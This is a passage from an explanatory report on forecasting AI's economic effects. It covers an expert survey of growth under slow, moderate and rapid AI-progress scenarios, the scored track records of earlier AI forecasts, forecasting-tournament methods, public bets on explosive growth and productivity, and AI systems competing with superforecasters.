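| Growth to 2030, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
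| Growth to 2030 if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth 2045–49, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth 2045–49 if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight range from 1.9 to 2.1 percent. In the rapid scenario, growth would be about as fast as in the United States after the Second World War. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10 percent or more in the late 2040s in that scenario, but no group's median came near the 30 percent that some models produce.

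The 14 percent is the chance that a panel of experts in 2030 will pick the rapid scenario as the best overall match, which isn't quite the chance that every part of it comes true. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run this survey, had a similar problem with its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked LEAP respondents what share of a future panel would choose each scenario. Readers objected that the first version of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* treated the answers as probabilities, and the institute revised it. The two can differ because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20 percent of the panel to call it rapid.

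Respondents were also shown the averages from an earlier panel, which were 30, 48 and 22 percent. Seeing the 48 percent figure may have influenced the economists' own answer of 47.4 percent for moderate progress.

### Do the forecasts fit together?

The economists' medians for growth to 2030 were 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 with moderate and 3.3 with rapid. Weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, they average

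0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47 percent

That nearly matches their overall forecast of 2.5 percent. The AI experts' forecasts for the late 2040s match less closely, with a weighted average of 3.7 percent and an overall median of 3.0 percent.

Forecasters can give answers with a gap like that and still be consistent, because the survey asked for medians and only means have to average out in this way. Suppose a forecaster sees a 14 percent chance of 10 percent growth and otherwise expects exactly 2 percent. Their mean forecast is 3.1 percent, but their median is 2 percent because they give that outcome an 86 percent chance. A median forecast can therefore be low even when the forecaster sees a small chance of very fast growth.

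Taking the median of a group can create a gap too. In this invented example, each person's overall forecast is exactly the weighted average of their own two scenarios:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth otherwise | Growth if rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 2% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Ben | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Carla | 50% | 2% | 4% | 3.0% |
| Median | 10% | 2% | 4% | 2.8% |

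Combining the medians gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 percent, but the median overall forecast is 2.8 percent. The two can differ because the medians in each column come from different people.

Karger and colleagues also checked each person's forecasts for consistency. If someone's overall forecast lay outside the range of their three scenario forecasts, the researchers invited them to revise it and dropped any forecast that still fell outside the range. They applied a much looser test when comparing the overall forecast with the weighted average of the scenario forecasts. By the formula in their appendix, they flagged an overall forecast of 2.5 percent only if the weighted average was more than 12.5 percentage points away.

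### Why capable AI adds so little

The average economist gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet the typical overall growth forecast was close to the recent rate. In their written explanations, economists most often pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, lower immigration and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

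The timing of the question explains part of the small effect. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast stops at the beginning of that year, so most of the growth would have to happen before AI reached the level described. The first year of the forecast period was also nearly over when the survey began. The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 are a better test, but they are also hard to interpret because the scenarios may differ less by then. A person who expects slow progress until 2030 may still expect AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2045.

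Survey respondents saw a chart of past growth next to the question. Karger and colleagues suggest that this may have kept their forecasts too close to the historical average.

Economists expected employment to depart further from its past trend than growth. The share of people over 16 who have a job or are looking for one was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. The median economist expected it to fall to 55 percent by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and to 59.2 percent if it is slow. In a population of 270 million, that 4.2-point difference is about 11 million workers. They expected unemployment of only 6 percent in the rapid scenario, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work.

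About a quarter of economists expected growth of at least 5 percent to 2030 under rapid progress, which the median again does not show. They also expected fewer people to work, with a median forecast of 46.6 percent of people in the workforce in 2050, compared with 58 percent among the other economists.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about economics?

Two people may give different growth forecasts because they disagree about how quickly AI will improve or about what capable AI will do to the economy. Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for their respondents.

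They used a standard way of splitting up variance, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. Imagine choosing a scenario at random according to the economists' probabilities, then choosing an economist, then drawing a growth rate from that economist's range for the scenario. If you repeat this many times, the growth rates have a variance of 2.2 (a standard deviation of about 1.5 points), which comes from four sources:

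| Source of variance in forecasts of growth to 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities | 0.3% |

Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement among the economists, and the second accounts for 98 percent of it. Most of the total comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth, which was large even when they were told how far AI would advance.

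In a simpler comparison, too, the economists who thought rapid AI progress more likely didn't expect more growth from it. Assuming rapid progress, those who had given it an above-median probability expected growth of 3.3 percent, and the rest expected 3.5 percent. Their overall forecasts were 2.6 and 2.2 percent, respectively.

But the 0.3 percent is so small partly because economists expect rapid progress to add little growth. The published figures imply about one percentage point. The share depends on the variance of their probabilities multiplied by the square of that extra growth. Even if half the economists were certain of rapid progress and half were certain there would be none, their disagreement about whether it would happen would add only 0.24 to the variance, less than the 0.36 from disagreement about its effects. If they expected ten extra points of growth instead, the actual spread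 of their probabilities would add about 0.7.

Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth if it happens, while the other gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. Most of their disagreement is about how fast AI will progress.

The scenarios also leave room for disagreement about AI. Two economists who both imagine rapid progress may have quite different AI systems in mind, and the method counts the resulting gap between their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is limited, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenario in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides disagreement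 between those two. This probably matters little, because their growth forecasts differ by only 0.6 points.

Both conclusions can therefore be right about the forecasts they describe. Cunningham's comparison includes Acemoglu, who assumed that AI would affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, and Korinek and Suh, who assumed that it would do all tasks within twenty. These different assumptions about the pace of AI explain most of the difference between the forecasts. Karger and colleagues gave all their respondents the same descriptions of AI progress, and most of the economists expected a modest effect even from the most advanced AI described.

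Those economists may not have fully pictured the rapid scenario. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, writes that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He then concluded that this might happen and that things would "go bananas" if it did. This is one economist's experience, but researchers could test the idea more widely with a survey that describes an economy in which machines do all work at lower cost than people, and see whether the growth forecasts stay near 3.5 percent.

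### The 2030 scenarios and the AI of late 2026

AI already matches much of the slow scenario, four years before the date the scenarios describe. METR found that the best model in August 2025 had about a 50 percent chance of completing programming tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes. If that length doubled every seven months, it reached 11 hours by December 2026; if it doubled every four months, it reached about 37 hours, or nearly five working days. The slow scenario requires AI to do about half of the eight-hour jobs, and it probably can by now. The moderate scenario requires almost all five-day jobs, which is much harder than half of them. METR's tasks are also tidier than most freelance jobs, though AI passes 41 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which cover many kinds of work besides programming.

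In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond the slow scenario, in which it "rarely" solves difficult problems. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026.

Robots are much further behind. The survey counts a capability only if it costs no more than a person, and Anthropic estimates that robots still cost more than a worker for nearly all job tasks.

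A panel in 2030 would choose the slow scenario only if AI improved very little in the next four years or the panel gave a lot of weight to robots. The economists' 38.6 percent for slow progress therefore looks too high now. Opinions may have begun to change while the survey was still open. When LEAP asked about the same scenarios in February 2026, its median economist gave slow progress 25 percent and rapid progress 20 percent, compared with 40 and 10 percent in the main survey. The two panels had different members, so changed opinions may not explain all of the difference.

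New probabilities would hardly change the growth forecast, however. Suppose economists now gave 15 percent to slow progress, 55 to moderate and 30 to rapid. With the same scenario forecasts, expected growth would be

0.15 × 2.0 + 0.55 × 2.6 + 0.30 × 3.3 = 2.7 percent

So doubling the chance of rapid progress would raise the growth forecast by only about 0.25 points. LEAP's economists, who thought rapid progress more likely, gave the same median of 2.5 percent. The economists' growth forecast depends far more on whether capable AI would add one point to growth or ten, and we can't learn that from better models until firms use them widely.

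### How earlier forecasts of AI scored

The best test of long-range forecasts about AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that could be answered by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI.

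The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the AI questions. Three were about benchmarks, standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). A fourth asked whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

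| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' average answer has a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, and the experts' has 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The questions named the right kind of progress, but the forecasters expected it later than it came. The four misses are not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this affected every question.

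Superforecasters were the most sceptical group in 2022, and in the 2026 survey they again gave the lowest probability to rapid progress. This is some reason to adjust their forecasts of AI's capabilities upwards. It is a much weaker reason to adjust their growth forecasts, because the tournament's results cover AI's performance in tests and not its economic effects.

Forecasts for a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median predictions from around the start of 2025 with the results at the end of the year. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 62 percent and the result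 was 82. Forecasters expected large improvements on all of these tests, and where they clearly missed, their predictions were too low.

A shorter horizon probably helped, because errors in the assumed pace of progress had less time to build up. Forecasters in early 2025 had also seen OpenAI's o3 model raise the FrontierMath record from 2 to 24 percent, so the year's progress was much less surprising.

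### The researchers' own predictions

Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when AI will reach particular abilities. In the first survey, researchers expected AI to write high-school essays as well as people by 2026, but it could do so by about 2023. They were roughly right that AI would match amateur translators by 2024. They expected AI to produce mathematical research good enough for top journals around 2060, but it is already doing so.

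In a 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers gave a median date of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every task, down from 2060 a year earlier. For AI that could fully automate every occupation, the median was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that the wording affected the answers as much as any view about AI. Nobody can score either date yet, but a forecaster should hesitate to use either one in a growth model.

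LEAP should eventually provide a better record because it asks the same people precise questions over three years, but most of the answers aren't due yet. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports large disagreements, even among superforecasters. The median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, was low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60 percent of the problems by 2030. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel answered a question about AI's effect on society for the second time in June 2026. Repeated questions show who changes their mind and whether they move toward the right answer.

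### What company leaders predicted

People who run AI companies know about unreleased models, but they have an interest in making AI sound important. Some of their forecasts have come true. In March 2021 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and ChatGPT was doing both by 2023. In June 2025 he predicted that systems that could work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and they did.

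Other forecasts were too early. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. The company started its first small service in Austin in June 2025. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but six months after his forecast it was writing far less than 90 percent of most other programmers' code.

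In May 2025 Amodei made his best-known economic forecast, that AI could raise American unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. The economists in the 2026 survey expected unemployment of 5 percent in 2030, or 6 percent if AI progress is rapid. The small effects on jobs so far are slight evidence against Amodei's forecast, but a sharp rise in unemployment just before the deadline would still prove him right.

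In these examples, the leaders were better at predicting what AI would do than how soon the rest of the economy would use it. Tesla needed both cars safe enough to run without a driver and permission to operate them, and a forecast about all code depends on thousands of companies changing how they work. But a few famous predictions are a poor sample, because people remember the spectacular successes and failures.

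Sets of predictions that were written down in advance and scored later are better evidence. In *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, Matthews says that the forecasts researchers Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 for 2025 were very accurate, and that their errors were mostly underestimates of AI revenue. Matthews also credits Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI before he wrote about explosive growth. In 2024 Aschenbrenner forecast $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026. By August 2026 analysts expected $794 billion of capital spending from five cloud companies alone. The two figures measure slightly different things, but his forecast was clearly too low, and most analysts' forecasts were even lower.

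Matthews, a journalist who dismissed worries about advanced AI in 2015, now thinks he was wrong to do so. He still doesn't expect economic growth of 30 percent a year. His doubt is reasonable, because accurate forecasts about AI's abilities and data centres don't show that forecasts of total economic output will also be accurate.

### What macroeconomists expect next

Economists who forecast the next few years think about AI mainly as a source of spending. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes the early December results of a regular survey of macroeconomists by the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The median respondent expected steady growth, much like the Philadelphia Fed's panel in November. Respondents most often said the next recession would start in 2029 or later, and they most often named a collapse in AI spending as its cause.

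The large cloud companies plan to raise their capital spending $500 billion above the 2026 level. That is about 1.6 percent of American GDP, though some of the money will go abroad or pay for imported chips, which add nothing to American output. If the companies cancelled the increase, economic growth would lose some support even if AI kept improving. Econbrowser adds that a fall in AI spending would be hard to separate from a stock market crash, because technology companies make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

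Economists have rarely predicted recessions even a year ahead, so the date of 2029 or later deserves little confidence. The answer about the cause is more useful for planning because it identifies something to watch, the spending plans of a few companies, which those companies update every quarter.

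## Which methods make numerical forecasts more accurate

The largest experiment on how to improve forecasts ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, a research agency that serves the American intelligence services, paid five teams of researchers to forecast world events. It gave them about 500 questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011, or whether gold would cost more than $1,850 an ounce on a certain day. The teams submitted new probabilities every day, and IARPA graded them with Brier scores.

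The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won so clearly that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. It randomly assigned several thousand volunteers to groups, which let the researchers measure the effect of each practice. The groups differed in whether volunteers got a short training in probability, which took less than an hour, and in whether they worked alone or discussed the questions in online teams. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), by Tetlock, Mellers and two colleagues, summarizes the gains. Training improved accuracy by about 10 percent, as did working in a team or a prediction market. Combining the forecasts with better statistical methods improved accuracy by about 35 percent over a plain average.

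A gain of 10 percent is modest, roughly what a forecaster gets by saying 57 percent instead of 55 percent for an event that then happens. But the training required very little for what it achieved, and the effect lasted, staying between 6 and 11 percent in each of the four years.

After each year, the project also put its top 2 percent of forecasters, the superforecasters, into teams of their own. About 70 percent of them stayed in the top group the next year, far more than luck alone would produce. How much selection alone added is harder to determine, because superforecasters also got better teammates. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that intelligence and time spent thinking were both linked to accuracy, but neither was the dominant factor. The best forecasters also updated more often, though part of that link is probably automatic,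 because questions become easier to forecast as their deadlines approach.

### Combining people and combining models

The project's combining method gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts, then pushed the average away from 50 percent. A common formula turns an average p into

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a is above 1. With a at 2, an average of 70 percent becomes 84 percent. This makes sense if the forecasters have different evidence. Five people who each lean towards "yes" for a different reason would be more confident if they knew all five reasons. If all five read the same newspaper article, there is nothing to add up, and the average should stay at 70.

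In forecasting AI's economic effects, Acemoglu, the OECD, Anthropic's economists, and Aghion and Bunel all relied on the same 2023 ratings of which tasks a language model could speed up. Agreement among their forecasts would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among forecasts that used separate data.

Averaging helps with statistical models too. Since 1982, Spyros Makridakis has run competitions that test forecasting methods on thousands of real data series. The fourth used 100,000 series from business, finance, economics and other fields (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, *The M4 Competition*, 2018). Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of standard statistical methods. The winner, which mixed a statistical method with a neural network, was nearly 10 percent more accurate than the simple combination the organisers used as a benchmark.

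Combining works because errors partly cancel. If two unbiased forecasts have the same error variance σ² and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has a variance of

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two equally accurate forecasts halves the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 5 percent if the correlation is 0.9. The errors of the IMF and private forecasters are even more closely correlated than that. A forecaster therefore gains more from adding one model built on a different theory than from adding a tenth version of the same model.

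For AI growth forecasts, the kind of average matters almost as much as the decision to average. Acemoglu's ten-year gain of 0.66 percent and Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent have an ordinary average of 3.7 percent and a geometric average (the square root of their product) of 2.1 percent. The geometric average is probably the more natural choice because each forecast is the product of its inputs. Neither average can account for AI automating the production of ideas, because the formula behind both forecasts has no term for it. Aghion and Bunel warn that the gains they forecast will fade without such automation.

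### From months to decades

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project had horizons of one to six months. A ten-year growth forecast has a horizon at least 20 times as long. Forecasts of the yearly series in the M4 competition went further, but only to six years, and the methods extended past patterns, an approach that fails after a structural break.

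Muehlhauser looked for a study that tested a large and varied set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and that avoided problems such as vague wording and missing probabilities. He found none, though Tetlock's research came closest. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would become nuclear powers and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

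In one study of long-range forecasts, specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they were no better at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where expertise hadn't helped in the short run. This is some evidence that long-range skill exists and that short-range results can indicate which topics allow it. However, the study was small and gave people little time to think. Its results also depended on a few events. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

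These findings have little bearing on explosive growth. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, in 5 to 25 percent of cases over 25 years. Annual growth of 15 percent is so rare in rich countries that it would not have qualified for their test. In Tetlock's earlier work on shorter horizons, experts had trouble forecasting economic indicators more accurately than a simple extension of past averages.

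Teamwork may also help less with long-range disputes. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters discuss threats such as AI for four months and rewarded them for sharing their best arguments. Neither group changed the other's mind much. Teams in a tournament about next month's events soon see who was wrong and learn whose arguments to trust, but people forecasting events at the end of the century don't get that feedback.

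One skill from the tournaments does carry over to long horizons, because it is arithmetic. If an event has a probability of f each year, and the years are independent, its probability over T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1 percent yearly risk, which compounds to 63.4 percent over a century. The same calculation can check AI forecasts for consistency. A 20 percent chance of explosive growth by the end of 2033, the break-even point of MacAskill's bet with Moll, works out to about 3 percent a year. If the yearly chance stayed at 3 percent, the cumulative chance would reach about 52 percent by 2050. Someone who says 20 percent by 2033 and 25 percent by 2050 must think that the yearly chance falls sharply after 2033. That could be reasonable, for example if a shortage of chips or money is likely to stall AI progress, but the forecaster should be able to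 explain why.

### A range from past errors

A forecaster can get an honest range from the record without any theory. They collect earlier forecasts of the same quantity, made equally far ahead, work out how large the misses were, and put that distance on both sides of the new forecast. Ten-year forecasts of American productivity growth have been too low by up to 1.2 percentage points and too high by the same amount. The professional forecasters' 2026 figure of 1.8 percent therefore deserves a range of roughly

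1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 percent to 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.0 percent

After ten years, output per hour would be 6 percent higher at the bottom of the range and 34 percent higher at the top.

The range deserves about 75 percent confidence if 1.2 points is the largest of three independent errors. If the next error comes from the same distribution as n independent earlier ones, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the largest, which is one in four when n is three. Only three separate ten-year periods have fit since 1992. A 95 percent range would need 19 independent errors, or 190 years of ten-year forecasts.

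Ranges calculated from a model's own formula tend to be worse. Makridakis and his colleagues found that the two best methods in the M4 competition produced 95 percent ranges that were about right. They said they knew of no earlier methods that had done this. Other methods had usually made the ranges much too narrow.

The range from 0.6 to 3.0 percent covers only errors of a size that forecasters have already made, all in decades when productivity grew by 1.3 to 3.0 percent a year. Machines didn't take over most office work in any of those decades, so past errors don't measure how wrong a forecast would be in a decade when they did. Even the 4 to 5 percent GDP growth that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline would probably put productivity growth above 3.0 percent, since Americans' working hours are growing slowly.

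It is better to keep the range and state separately how likely growth is to leave the historical pattern, because a range wide enough to cover everything would be useless for ordinary planning. If the range has a 75 percent chance of covering the outcome when the pattern holds, and a forecaster sees a 10 percent chance that it won't hold, the range covers the outcome with a probability of about 0.90 × 0.75, or 68 percent. The 75 percent comes from the record, while the 10 percent is a judgement that readers can replace with their own.

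### Splitting the forecast and dating its parts

To notice when a forecast needs to change, a forecaster has to publish separate numbers for what AI can do, how much firms use it, and how that use affects output. Errors in these numbers can cancel out, so a combined forecast can look right even when the estimates behind it are wrong. If an economist expects AI to be able to do 20 percent of tasks by 2028 and firms to use it for 20 percent of those, the combined forecast is that AI will do 4 percent of all tasks. The result is the same if the true figures turn out to be 40 and 10 percent.

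The case for splitting forecasts is mostly logical. Splitting makes errors easier to find, but the tournaments didn't test whether it makes ten-year growth forecasts more accurate. Karger and colleagues used a version of this method when they asked for growth forecasts under three levels of AI progress. One of their superforecasters, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, argues in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that the split stops making sense for forecasts more than about ten years ahead. If AI can found companies and run most of their operations, the forecaster argues, capability and adoption are no longer separate, because the AI does the adopting. That forecaster expected growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, while the group median was 2.5 percent.

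The objection is good for 2045 but weaker for 2030, when AI's effects will still mostly depend on existing firms, hospitals and courts adopting it. A forecaster can keep the three numbers for the next few years and, for later years, add a separate case in which AI-run companies replace slower rivals.

Each input also needs a date. "20 percent of tasks exposed, from ratings made in March 2023" tells a reader in 2026 much more than "20 percent of tasks exposed". The date for the next revision should depend on how fast the input changes. An input that doubles every D months will be 25 percent out of date after

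D × log₂(1.25) ≈ 0.32 × D months

| Input | Doubled about every | 25 percent out of date after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of freelance projects AI completes | 3 months | 1 month |
| Length of programming tasks AI completes half the time | 4 to 7 months | 5 to 10 weeks |
| Share of American firms using AI | 12 months | 4 months |

The figure for firms is inflated because the Census Bureau widened its question. In a formula that multiplies its inputs, a 25 percent error in one input causes a 25 percent error in the result. Many banks and international organisations publish their forecasts only once a year, and such a forecast can use an input that is already badly out of date on the day of publication.

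Forecasters who revise often could also overreact to news, though private economists forecasting growth have usually revised too little. They have tended to follow one revision with another in the same direction, about a third as large. Before publishing a revision, a forecaster can therefore consider making it a third larger. But larger revisions aren't always better. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, traders bet heavily that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and chose the example itself.

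### What would settle it

Many old forecasts can't be scored. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which can't be checked without knowing how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. A 1972 prediction that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to check, and was slightly too high. Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to score. A 1967 forecast was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000, and researchers later found two sources that gave different figures for the actual number.

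The terms of Moll and MacAskill's bet, in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, deal with most of these problems. They specify the official data series for real GDP per head and require a quarter at least 15 percent above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. The comparison with the earlier peak prevents MacAskill from winning simply because output rebounded from a recession. If output per head fell from 100 to 88 in a deep recession and recovered to 102 a year later, it would have grown by 16 percent in that year but would be only 2 percent above its earlier peak.

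Other clauses in the bet cover unusual cases. Only human beings count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If the first figures show a rise between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. If the series disappears, a neutral arbiter decides the outcome.

Forecasts of modest effects need a rule about data revisions even more. In September 2026, new national accounts changed several years of American productivity figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revises 2024 productivity growth from 3.0 to 3.2 percent. That 0.2-point change is almost three times the yearly effect that Acemoglu expects from AI.

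Once a forecast is due, its author should publish its score alongside that of a simple alternative forecast. Without that comparison, a good score may only mean that the question was easy. Muehlhauser found that even for the most prominent long-range studies he knew, nobody connected with them seemed ever to have checked the results. Someone who forecasts growth to 2036 must wait ten years to score that forecast, but can also forecast the share of firms using AI in 2027 or the number of freelance projects AI completes that year. Those scores would show fairly soon whether the author understands how fast AI is spreading, though they wouldn't prove that the growth forecast is right.

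### Two bets

Bets discourage vague disagreement. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools of thought should agree on bets and keep a public record of who honours them, with reputation at stake instead of money. The evidence that betting itself improves accuracy is mixed. In the Good Judgment Project, prediction markets were more accurate than a plain average of people's stated probabilities, but less accurate than a weighted and adjusted average.

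Moll and MacAskill's odds show only that one side should put the chance of explosive growth above 20 percent and the other below it. The $300,000 total consists of three separate bets, in which Moll himself risks $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000. The stakes rise with consumer prices, and nobody has to set money aside. This avoids a common problem with long bets, where people demand better odds for locking up their savings, in this case for seven years. However, a loser could refuse to pay, though doing so would damage their reputation.

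The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a more modest bet, which Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) calls friendly. Brynjolfsson wins if American productivity outside farming grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon noted that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s, while Brynjolfsson expected AI to raise it after a slow start, as in the J-curve. They registered the bet with the website Long Bets. According to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the site requires at least $200 from each side and even odds. Because the odds are even, the bet shows only that each man thought he was more likely to win than lose.

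Brynjolfsson is ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that productivity had grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019. That period starts one quarter before the bet, so the following sum is approximate. Growth of 1.8 percent for ten years raises output per hour by 19.5 percent, and it has already risen by 15.8 percent. Growth of about 1 percent a year until the end of 2029 would be enough:

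1.195 / 1.158 = 1.032, or about 1.0 percent a year for 3.25 years

Productivity varies so much that an average over 3.25 years has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Brynjolfsson has nearly a 90 percent chance of winning his bet if the underlying growth rate is 2 percent, and about a 75 percent chance if it is 1.5 percent. Metaculus forecasters put the probability that private nonfarm business productivity growth will average over 1.8 percent per year at 66 percent, but there are only 14 of them, and some may not have updated since the latest data. A severe recession or another large revision could still change the result.

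A win for Brynjolfsson would be weak evidence about AI's effect on productivity, because the bet's terms don't mention AI. Çakır Melek and Miller found that differences in AI adoption explain little of the recent productivity gain. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, even one of Brynjolfsson's business partners reports the economist Daniel Rock's view that the AI contribution to today's figures comes from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up. To test whether AI is the cause, a bet would need a second condition, such as productivity rising fastest in the industries that use AI most.

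### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts cheaply enough to update thousands of them every day. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main comparison of AI and human forecasters. Its questions are only about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in its training data. "Dataset questions" come from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market questions" from forecasting websites.

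The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported an early comparison in which the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. Slightly ahead of that projection, in July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. Cassi's system uses some of the methods that worked for people: it searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above them in early results.

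"Statistically level" means that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing it. The superforecasters' predictions also date from 2024 and covered different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty to compare them with newer models. Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating were part of what made superforecasters accurate. It adds that Metaculus's professional forecasters have beaten AI by a large margin in every quarterly competition on the site. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

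A more serious doubt is that the AI systems may add nothing to the market prices they see. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked every entrant with enough settled market questions up to 11 August 2026. 442 of these entrants scored worse than the market price, and none reliably beat it, though Cassi's system and the human superforecasters came closest. Copying the price is a good strategy for a question that already has a busy market, but no such market exists for American productivity in 2036.

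The Financial Times tested how well AI could forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI did as well as the market but no better, and relied heavily on market prices in its reasoning. The decisions were weeks or months away when the AI forecast them. ForecastBench also includes economic series, but it has run only since 2024, so it cannot yet have scored forecasts made more than about two years ahead.

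An AI forecaster could keep a long-range forecast up to date by checking the inputs every week and recalculating the result. But its judgement about the 2030s has no better record than an economist's, and the AI probably learned much of what it knows from the same published forecasts.

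## Scenario analysis and plans that hold up in several futures

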